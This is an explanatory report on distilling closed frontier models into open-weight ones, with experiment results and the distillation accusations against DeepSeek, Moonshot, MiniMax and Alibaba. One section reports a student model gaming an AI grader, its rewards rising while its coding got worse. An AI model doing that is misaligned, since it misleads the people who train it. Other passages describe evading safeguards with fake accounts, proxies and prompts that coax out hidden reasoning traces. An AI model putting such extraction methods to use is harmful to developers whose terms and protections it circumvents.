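# Distillation from closed frontier models and the catch-up of open-weight AI

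## What distillation is and why it matters for restricting frontier AI

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It became a foreign policy issue when American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling models they did not own. It also matters for deciding how fast AI should advance. If the United States slowed or restricted its most capable models, trailing developers might overtake it, or they might lose the models they learn from.

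### Closed models, open-weight models and the gap

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes models by what their developers do with the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, keeps them on its own servers. Customers use a closed model through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer or withdraw the model altogether, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do either once people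 have downloaded it.

The best-known developers of open-weight models are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax, and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). They are followers in that their best models trail the frontier (the most capable models yet built) and they learn from the developers ahead of them.

Analysts usually measure the gap as the number of months since the best frontier model was only as capable as the follower's best model is now. If a Chinese model released in October matches the best American model available in April, the gap is six months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months for open-weight models in general.

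### How one model learns from another

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet. By the end of this stage it has learned many facts and patterns but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example responses, such as good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks, typically in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward when its answer passes an automatic check.

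The simplest way to distill a model is through supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a developer asks a closed model, the teacher, when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The teacher answers, "Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40. Thirty-five minutes more is 12:15." The developer stores the question and answer as a pair and trains the student to reproduce the answer when given the question. At each point in the answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). Say it gives "12:15" a probability of 10% after "Thirty-five minutes more is". The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 here, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 90%, the penalty would be about 0.1. The student can learn the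 general method, rather than the answer to this one question, from hundreds of thousands of such pairs covering many kinds of problem.

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that "distillation" traditionally had a narrower meaning: the student learned from the teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs, rather than from the correct answer alone. In the train example, it would learn that the teacher gave 97% to "12:15" and 2% to "quarter", which is more information per word. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that the accused companies obtain such probabilities from closed models. They can collect text, and the current dispute is about training on that text.

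The most valuable text for distillation is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The answer to a hard math problem may be a single number, and a student model that learns to reproduce it learns little about how to find it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that many American developers hide these traces to keep competitors from training on them. Hiding them protects some skills better than others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that when Claude does programming work through the API, the customer still receives its sequence of actions, such as which files to edit and which tests to run. A competitor can record those actions, keep the ones that led to working code and train on them without the hidden reasoning.

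A teacher model is also useful outside fine-tuning. CNAS describes developers using one to write new training text, filter errors and duplicates out of existing data, and grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. When graded, the student learns from its scores instead of imitating the teacher. Grading matters most for tasks that no simple check can judge, such as translating a whole program into another programming language so that it still works as intended.

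The stages also build on one another. Reinforcement learning teaches a model something only when some of its attempts succeed. A model that solves one problem in ten thousand spends nearly all its computing time on failures. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten, the same computing time yields far more successes to learn from. (The rates are invented, but CNAS describes the effect.) A teacher can therefore help a student beyond what the student copies directly, which makes the teacher's contribution hard to measure from the finished model.

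### Who may distil from whom

Distillation is legal and common. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells tools that let customers make specialised versions of its models. Developers also distil other developers' models where the licence allows it. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models.

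Anthropic and OpenAI restrict distillation of their closed models by contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the text that Claude returns but may not use the service "to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users likewise own the output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. One version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes exceptions for customers who fine-tune OpenAI's own models or who build data-sorting tools that they don't share with others.

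Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it. American companies speak of "distillation attacks", and CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary. Lambert dislikes the term "distillation attacks" because distillation is an ordinary technique. He thinks the blame belongs on faking identities and tricking models into revealing hidden text, which companies should call abuse or jailbreaking. He also says companies have largely not enforced their clauses against training competing models. The Olmo models he works on learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

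Sokhansanj draws much the same legal line. A distiller does not break into the developer's systems or copy the weights, and breaching the terms of service is not by itself theft, though using false accounts to get around a ban may break American computer-crime law. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, notes that a Western developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model but may not use GPT or Claude outputs in the same way. If the Chinese model was itself trained partly on GPT or Claude outputs, the Western developer benefits from them indirectly.

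Distillation matters for AI policy mainly if large developers use it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so in early 2025, as Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* reports, and other American companies have since accused most of the leading developers that trail them.

### Two predictions about a restricted frontier

A government or a group of companies could restrict frontier AI by limiting the computing power used for training, holding finished models back for months of safety tests, or selling the strongest models only to vetted customers. People who agree about the merits of such measures still disagree about what developers behind the frontier would do next.

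The displacement prediction is that restricting American models would strengthen Chinese open-weight developers. Businesses that cannot get the newest American model would use the best one they can get, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Users and revenue would shift to open-weight models, as would the work of programmers who build tools around whichever model they use. Chinese developers, whom American rules do not bind, would continue at the same speed with more customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that they would keep up their speed even if they gained no customers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead."

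If followers depend on learning from frontier models, restricting those models should slow the followers too. *America First*, a commentary on whether the United States could slow AI alone, points out that some opponents of restriction warn that China would overtake a slower America, but also say that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If the second claim is right, the first needs a better argument than it usually gets. The commentary acknowledges that its own case is speculation based on thin evidence.

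An invented example shows how much the two predictions differ. Suppose the frontier advances one point a month and the follower is six months, and therefore six points, behind. The frontier then slows to half a point a month. If the follower keeps its old speed, it catches up after twelve months and then leads. If it can only go where the frontier was six months earlier, it continues at full speed for six months, while it covers the frontier's progress from before the slowdown, and then also slows to half a point a month. It then stays three points behind, which is still six months at the new pace. So even under the dependence prediction, followers would appear unaffected in the first months after a restriction, and an observer could learn very little from their progress during that time.

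The best-known analogy for the dependence prediction comes from "China increasingly depends on copying American AI", an October 2026 Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. It compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and who slows when the boat does. The article attributes this dependence to reinforcement learning. American firms now devote more than half their computing resources to it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and a follower can distil the resulting skills without paying for the search that produced them.

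The water-skiing comparison overstates China's dependence on American companies, since a water-skier can't move without the boat. The article itself grants that much of China's progress is homegrown and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. A director of an institute at Fudan University objected on these grounds in Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition 'water-skiing' is mere self-deception*. He asked why American companies don't all lie down and sleep if standing still would stop China. This is a weak argument, because a company that stopped alone would lose to its American rivals whatever happened in China. His better argument is that Chinese teams publish their own research and engineering advances, so their progress would not stop if American progress did.

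ChinaTalk prefers to compare catching up to drafting in cycling, where a rider who shelters behind the leader uses less energy but still has to pedal. Drafting covers every saving that comes from going second, including distillation. A follower can also read about techniques that others have already proved, and buy training tasks and datasets months later at a fraction of the price. Blocking only distillation would leave these other savings in place, whereas slowing the frontier would in time reduce all of them.

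### What the dependence prediction requires

Restricting distillation can slow followers substantially only if the teacher contributes a great deal. That contribution is the difference between the follower's model and the one the same developer would have trained with the same staff and chips but no teacher. CNAS explains that outsiders can't measure this directly because it would take two full training runs, one with the distilled data and one without, and they have neither the data nor the starting model. Counting the answers a company collected doesn't measure it either. Sokhansanj raises the possibility that distillation mostly benefits smaller models and adds only a little to those near the frontier, in which case taking the teacher away would do little to slow the leading followers.

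It also has to be hard to replace. A follower without Claude could turn to its own larger models, more reinforcement learning, or another follower's open weights. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill from an American model, the others can freely distil it from that developer, so a single company with access might supply the rest. But a substitute that itself trails the frontier can only help other followers catch up with the leading one. It has no skills from further ahead to pass on, so the leading follower would have to find those through its own, more expensive search.

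The restriction must also actually cut off access to the teacher model. A ban on Chinese customers may not do so, since ChinaTalk describes a market of resellers who provide access to Claude through overseas proxies, some of whom also sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Holding back new models denies followers a better teacher but leaves the existing ones on sale. Slowing down training has the same effect for as long as the slowdown lasts. Followers also keep the answers they have already stored. A follower six months behind can keep learning from existing models, and the lack of a newer one slows it down only after it has caught up with them.

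## Experiments on what a student model gains from a teacher

Researchers have measured how much smaller models gain from a teacher by training some on the teacher's outputs and others without them. The gains are large, at least in mathematics. One very large model trained through reinforcement learning alone did almost as well in mathematics as its successor did with worked examples, although it seems to have needed about twice as much computing for the reinforcement learning stage.

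### Two training objectives

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its narrower technical meaning, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. A model's last layer gives every possible output $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

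$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. If the teacher in the train example gives 97% to "12:15", 2% to "quarter" and 1% to a third word, a temperature of 2 turns these into about 80%, 12% and 8%. The less likely words now count for more in training, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks them. If $p_i$ is the teacher's softened probability and $q_i$ the student's at the same temperature, training minimises

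$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

A high temperature makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, and the factor $T^2$ compensates. This keeps the two parts of the training in proportion when the developer also trains the student on known correct answers.

The probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers can help a student learn. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. Once they had corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities had shown which other digits look a little like a 3.

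A developer who has only the teacher's text needs a different objective. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the penalty from the train example, summed over the whole answer. Minimising it makes the student as likely as possible to write exactly what the teacher wrote.

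An ordinary API returns text without the full probabilities behind it, so developers can train a student model only on the text. Lambert makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and says "synthetic data" describes today's practice better than "distillation".

The text still contains some of the missing information. Each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who asked the same question thousands of times could estimate those probabilities. A continuation with a probability of 2% would appear about once in fifty answers. But the developer would have to pay for every answer, while someone with the teacher's weights can read the probabilities directly.

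### From prompts to a trained student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) distilled Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model. They began with 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from the web, and collected a reasoning trace and an answer from Gemini for each. Discarding failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. To find the hard questions, they had two open-weight models attempt each one and dropped any that either model solved. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, covering 50 fields and favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

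Muennighoff and colleagues did not require correct answers, because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct. Developers with more data usually filter more strictly. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built the training set for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on general tasks such as writing and translation.

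Reinforcement learning can follow fine-tuning. In DeepSeek's version, the student writes 16 answers to each question. Lambert notes that generating such answers uses most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers can't replace them.

The teacher can still help by grading answers or cleaning data. Muennighoff and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the open-weight models' attempts and to sort the questions by field. Their student therefore benefited from two closed models, although only Gemini wrote its training text. DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, to compare some answers with reference solutions and to judge which of two responses was more helpful.

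When a model does the grading, the student may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Guo and colleagues observed rewards rising while the model got worse at programming, so they used rewards based on a model's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. A more reliable grader, such as a frontier model, would presumably let this kind of training run for longer.

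### Early students copied style more than ability

The best-known negative result comes from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly taken from conversations users posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. A 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

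The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did too in 13% of cases before training and 81% afterwards. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge apparently assumed that the confident, tidy answers were correct.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling the factual test, and training on them raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a far larger and more varied dataset or a stronger base model (the model produced by pre-training).

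Reasoning traces have since made distillation much more effective. The improvement can't come from the amount of data alone, because Gudibande and colleagues used up to 150 million tokens and *s1* used only 1,000 examples. By 2025, students started from much stronger base models, and teachers wrote out long solutions that students could learn to imitate. Unlike the name of a song's singer, which is a single fact, a worked geometry solution demonstrates methods that apply to other problems.

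### What students learn from reasoning traces

Most of these experiments use the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong high-school students. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from solved 8 of them. After training on 1,000 Gemini traces, it solved 15, and it solved 17 when they inserted the word "Wait" into its reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. Gemini solved 18. With only 30 problems, the one-problem difference between student and teacher means very little, but the improvement from 8 to 15 is substantial.

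Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran the same kind of experiment with far more data. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on R1's 800,000 examples. They left out reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of distillation. The table compares 32-billion-parameter models from both papers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Starting model for s1 | 26.7% |
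| Sky-T1 | 17,000 examples from QwQ, an open-weight model | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 examples from R1 | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% |

The teams tested their models in slightly different ways, so small differences between their scores are not meaningful. Still, the first 1,000 examples added about as many points as the next 799,000, even though the larger set came from a better teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training on all 59,000 of their examples was not substantially better than training on the 1,000 they had selected, while training on 1,000 picked at random was much worse. A follower that could collect only a few thousand well-chosen traces might therefore keep much of the benefit, at least for competition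 mathematics.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and has about twenty times as many parameters as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The student was also within ten points of R1 on tests of graduate-level science (62.1% against 71.5%) and competitive programming (57.2% against 65.9%).

The Economist article in Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. It attributes the result to a July 2026 paper in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, but doesn't name the paper or the test. The number of examples matches the R1 set, so this is probably a new measurement of one of the same student models, and it adds little to DeepSeek's own figures.

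Newer closed teachers do not guarantee such gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On grade-school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% for a version trained only on questions and answers. On harder competition problems, the student scored only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for the version trained without traces. The teachers could certainly solve more of the harder problems, so the limit was probably the student's size.

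Gains can be uneven even within one task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student with under a billion parameters to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. Like the ChatGPT imitators, it copied the form of a good answer more easily than its accuracy.

### Distilled examples against reinforcement learning

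These comparisons may exaggerate how much a large developer depends on its teacher. Perhaps distilled examples only give a model a starting point, and most of its ability comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. If so, a developer that lost its teacher would keep the more important part of its training. Lambert partly agrees, writing in Interconnects that a stronger teacher helps less now that the best models need reinforcement learning at scale. He doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pre-training. He also points out that adding a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem.

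DeepSeek tested how far a model can get without worked examples. Guo and colleagues trained V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, using only questions and automatic checks of its answers. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored only 1.9 points lower than R1, which did learn from examples. However, R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning.

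Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, may have learned indirectly from OpenAI models, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. In response, they cite a similar run with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, one month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. The improvement therefore can't have come from reasoning models' traces, though ordinary chatbot answers in the training data might still have helped.

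Small models benefit much less from reinforcement learning alone. Two smaller models that DeepSeek tried, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, barely improved on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table did improve, but after more than 10,000 steps it was still 25.6 points behind the version distilled from R1. Guo and colleagues conclude that a small model is better off with a teacher. The leading followers build very large models, so R1-Zero is a better guide than these small models to how they would do without a teacher.

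DeepSeek's scores for the intermediate versions of R1 suggest that examples and reinforcement learning can largely replace each other in mathematics. After fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning examples, V3-Base scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. R1-Zero scored even higher using reinforcement learning without the examples, so the gain from fine-tuning doesn't show how much the final score depended on them. For the same reason, measuring how much a follower's model improves when it trains on Claude's answers would overstate how much worse the model would be without Claude.

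Worked examples mattered more outside mathematics. On Aider, a test of editing program code, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came when DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, which included software engineering. R1 also scored far higher than R1-Zero on tests of how well a model follows instructions and how much people like its answers. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek's own models generated the reasoning examples, so the results show that examples help but not that they must come from a closed American model.

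Developers can also combine the two methods in on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher then supplies its probabilities for each token of that attempt. This gives the student much more feedback than a single reward at the end. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), on-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a set of mathematics tests from 65.6% to 79.2% when the most common of several answers was graded. A student with 0.6 billion parameters did not improve by this measure. The usual form of the method requires the teacher's probabilities, so a follower could use it with another follower's open-weight model but not with Claude.

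### What a better start saves

The reward calculation in DeepSeek's method shows why a good starting point saves computing. Each of the 16 answers to a question receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all 16 rewards. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

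With the invented success rates from the earlier discussion of training stages, a model that solves one problem in ten thousand will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts on only about 0.16% of questions. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to one in ten, that share rises to 81%, so it can learn from about 500 times as many questions. A developer without a teacher could keep sampling until the model found a solution by luck, then fine-tune on that solution. This would take ten thousand attempts on average, or 88 million tokens at R1's average of about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per competition problem. A teacher that solves the problem half the time would need two attempts on average.

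The saving from examples shrinks quickly when the model already succeeds sometimes. V3-Base could solve 15.6% of AIME problems before R1-Zero's training began, which helps explain why R1-Zero could learn without examples. DeepSeek's figures give a rough estimate of the saving in such a case. R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours to train. R1 took less than half as much, about 46,000, including 5,000 to create the examples. The true saving was smaller, because the R1 figure leaves out whatever DeepSeek learned from building R1-Zero first. None of these figures include pre-training.

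Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied the saving in pre-training more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the objective that matches the teacher's full probabilities, and measured how well each student predicted ordinary web text. Distilled students needed less computing than ordinarily trained models to predict text equally well, up to a limit that was higher for larger students. Beyond that limit, ordinary training caught up, and given enough data or computing, distillation never produced a better model.

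Busbridge and colleagues advise against distillation if a developer has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student. A follower that uses Claude as the teacher is in a much better position, because Anthropic has already paid to train it. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher helps only up to a point. Beyond that, the teacher is too hard for the student to imitate and the student ends up worse, an effect they call the capacity gap.

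Their study supports the view that a teacher saves resources without raising the limit of what a student can eventually learn. That view may not apply fully to reasoning and programming, though. Ordinary web text is plentiful, so a developer without a teacher can train on more of it. But good solutions to very hard problems are scarce, and a developer has to produce them by reinforcement learning, hire experts to write them, or take them from a model that can already solve the problems.

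### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to set a rough upper bound on imitation, which is reasonable for a student that copies every answer, including the wrong ones. A developer who can check the answers and keep only the correct ones is less constrained, because the student can then train on solutions that the teacher finds only occasionally. R1, for example, solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts is correct for 90.0% of the problems.

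Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek did something similar with their own models. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on the general examples and filtered answers from the intermediate version of R1, which had scored 74.0% on AIME. The new model scored 78.1% before further reinforcement learning. Teacher and student were the same size, so the better data probably accounts for the improvement. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students predict text better than their teachers, without filtering for correct answers.

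A student can also learn from several teachers at once. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) averaged or otherwise combined five frontier models' judgements about which parts of a document attract readers' attention, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined scores. On this one narrow task, the student was statistically indistinguishable from the best single frontier model, though slightly below the five combined. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* also reports a case where the student outperformed its teacher, but attributes the result to unbalanced test labels.

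Commercial models may also have outperformed their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger model, Opus, and believes that Sonnet got much of its ability from distillation from internal versions of Opus. To him, arguing that Chinese models could never pass American ones because they distil is like arguing that Sonnet could never beat Opus. He still thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass American ones. Anthropic also had Opus's weights and training data, which a developer distilling through the API does not have.

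After distillation, reinforcement learning can improve a student further, since the reward comes from a check that doesn't depend on the teacher. But outscoring an older teacher on an existing test is easier than reaching new abilities before anyone else. Guo and colleagues call distillation economical and effective, but expect that going further may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. So a follower with no newer teacher could continue to improve, but its pace would depend on its own chips, training tasks and researchers.

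### Agentic coding and very large students

Most of these experiments tested mathematics and short programming problems. Much of the distillation that American companies complain about concerns agentic coding, where a model completes a long programming task by editing files and running commands, but few published experiments study this. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), researchers trained a verifier, a model that scores the commands an agent might run next, to reproduce a frontier model's scores. When comparing two commands, the verifier agreed with the frontier model 59.0% of the time before distillation and 74.6% after. It picked the same best command as the frontier model in 68.1% of cases during the first four turns of a task and 54.1% between turns 17 and 32. Higher agreement with the frontier model also does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

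A teacher could well matter more for agentic coding than for mathematics. A long task may produce a reward only at the end, after hundreds of steps that must all go reasonably well, so an untrained model will rarely succeed. Each attempt also takes a long time to check, which Guo and colleagues say kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering. R1-Zero solved 43.2% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, only slightly more than the 42.0% solved by DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model. Lambert likewise thinks distillation can bring massive gains in skills that a developer does not yet have its own methods for training. He expects Claude's advantage as a teacher of agentic work to fade within months as other models acquire the same skills.

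The students are also much smaller than the models that matter for policy. DeepSeek's largest distilled student had 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of R1's size. Most experiments used a teacher that was open-weight or belonged to the experimenters. *s1* and *The Distillation Game* used closed teachers, but their students had only 32 billion and 3 billion parameters. If R1-Zero is typical, larger students depend less on a teacher in mathematics. However, frontier developers are moving towards longer tasks with rarer rewards, where a good starting point helps more. No published experiment has trained a very large model for agentic coding both with and without a closed teacher, so how much such a teacher would help there is unknown.

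## What American companies say they observed

American developers cannot observe their competitors' training, but they keep records of requests to their own models. Anthropic has used these records to accuse the five best-known Chinese open-weight developers of distillation, and has attributed more than 200 million exchanges to them and other Chinese companies. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek. There is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese companies sought the outputs of American models and went to considerable trouble to get them. The American companies have published much less about how far these outputs improved the Chinese models.

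### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), press reports that month suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI models. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that the accusation was about hidden reasoning traces, which OpenAI thought DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing.

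OpenAI gave more detail to the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China, which published its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to obtain reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. It also said R1's phrasing and reasoning structure sometimes resembled those of OpenAI's models. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases, and judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

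The committee reached this judgment after meeting American industry leaders, so its report does not independently confirm the companies' allegations. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits the word "likely" and presents the use of unlawfully obtained material as a finding. The resemblance between the models is weak evidence by itself, because a model can pick up OpenAI's phrasing from the many ChatGPT answers on public web pages. OpenAI's claims about the employees' conduct are more serious, but nobody outside the company can check them.

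DeepSeek's researchers told referees during peer review of the R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American. Nature published the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies AI developers' disclosures, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says that some of those pages already contained OpenAI answers, but that it did not deliberately add any during the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

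OpenAI and DeepSeek could both be telling the truth. DeepSeek employees could have extracted reasoning traces that the company then left out of R1. They could also have used OpenAI models to grade answers for a different project. For R1, according to DeepSeek's paper, the judge was the company's own V3 model. R1-Zero's success without worked examples supports DeepSeek's side, but DeepSeek reported that result itself and has not published its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, welcomed its openness but thought it was too early to draw conclusions about how any DeepSeek model works internally, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

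On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models and of using new, better-disguised methods, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News International. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

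Code for collecting outputs in bulk is hard to explain as ordinary chatbot use, but it does not show which DeepSeek model, if any, was trained on the outputs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), treating the allegations as a sign that China relies on distillation to get around American controls on chip exports, though a company can use distillation without relying on it.

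Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the hidden reasoning traces.

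Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any. In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless cited this report and listed Google among the companies that have accused Chinese developers. Mahmood also stated as fact that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. Politicians and policy analysts have tended to drop the qualifications from allegations about distillation when repeating them.

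### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic has published much more detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it attributed about 190 million further exchanges to five companies. It also accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, and accused MiniMax again, but gave no counts for either.

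| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges (more than) | Period | What the company sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning; grading of answers; acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
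| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Agentic coding; tool use |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces for agentic tasks, software engineering and other long tasks |
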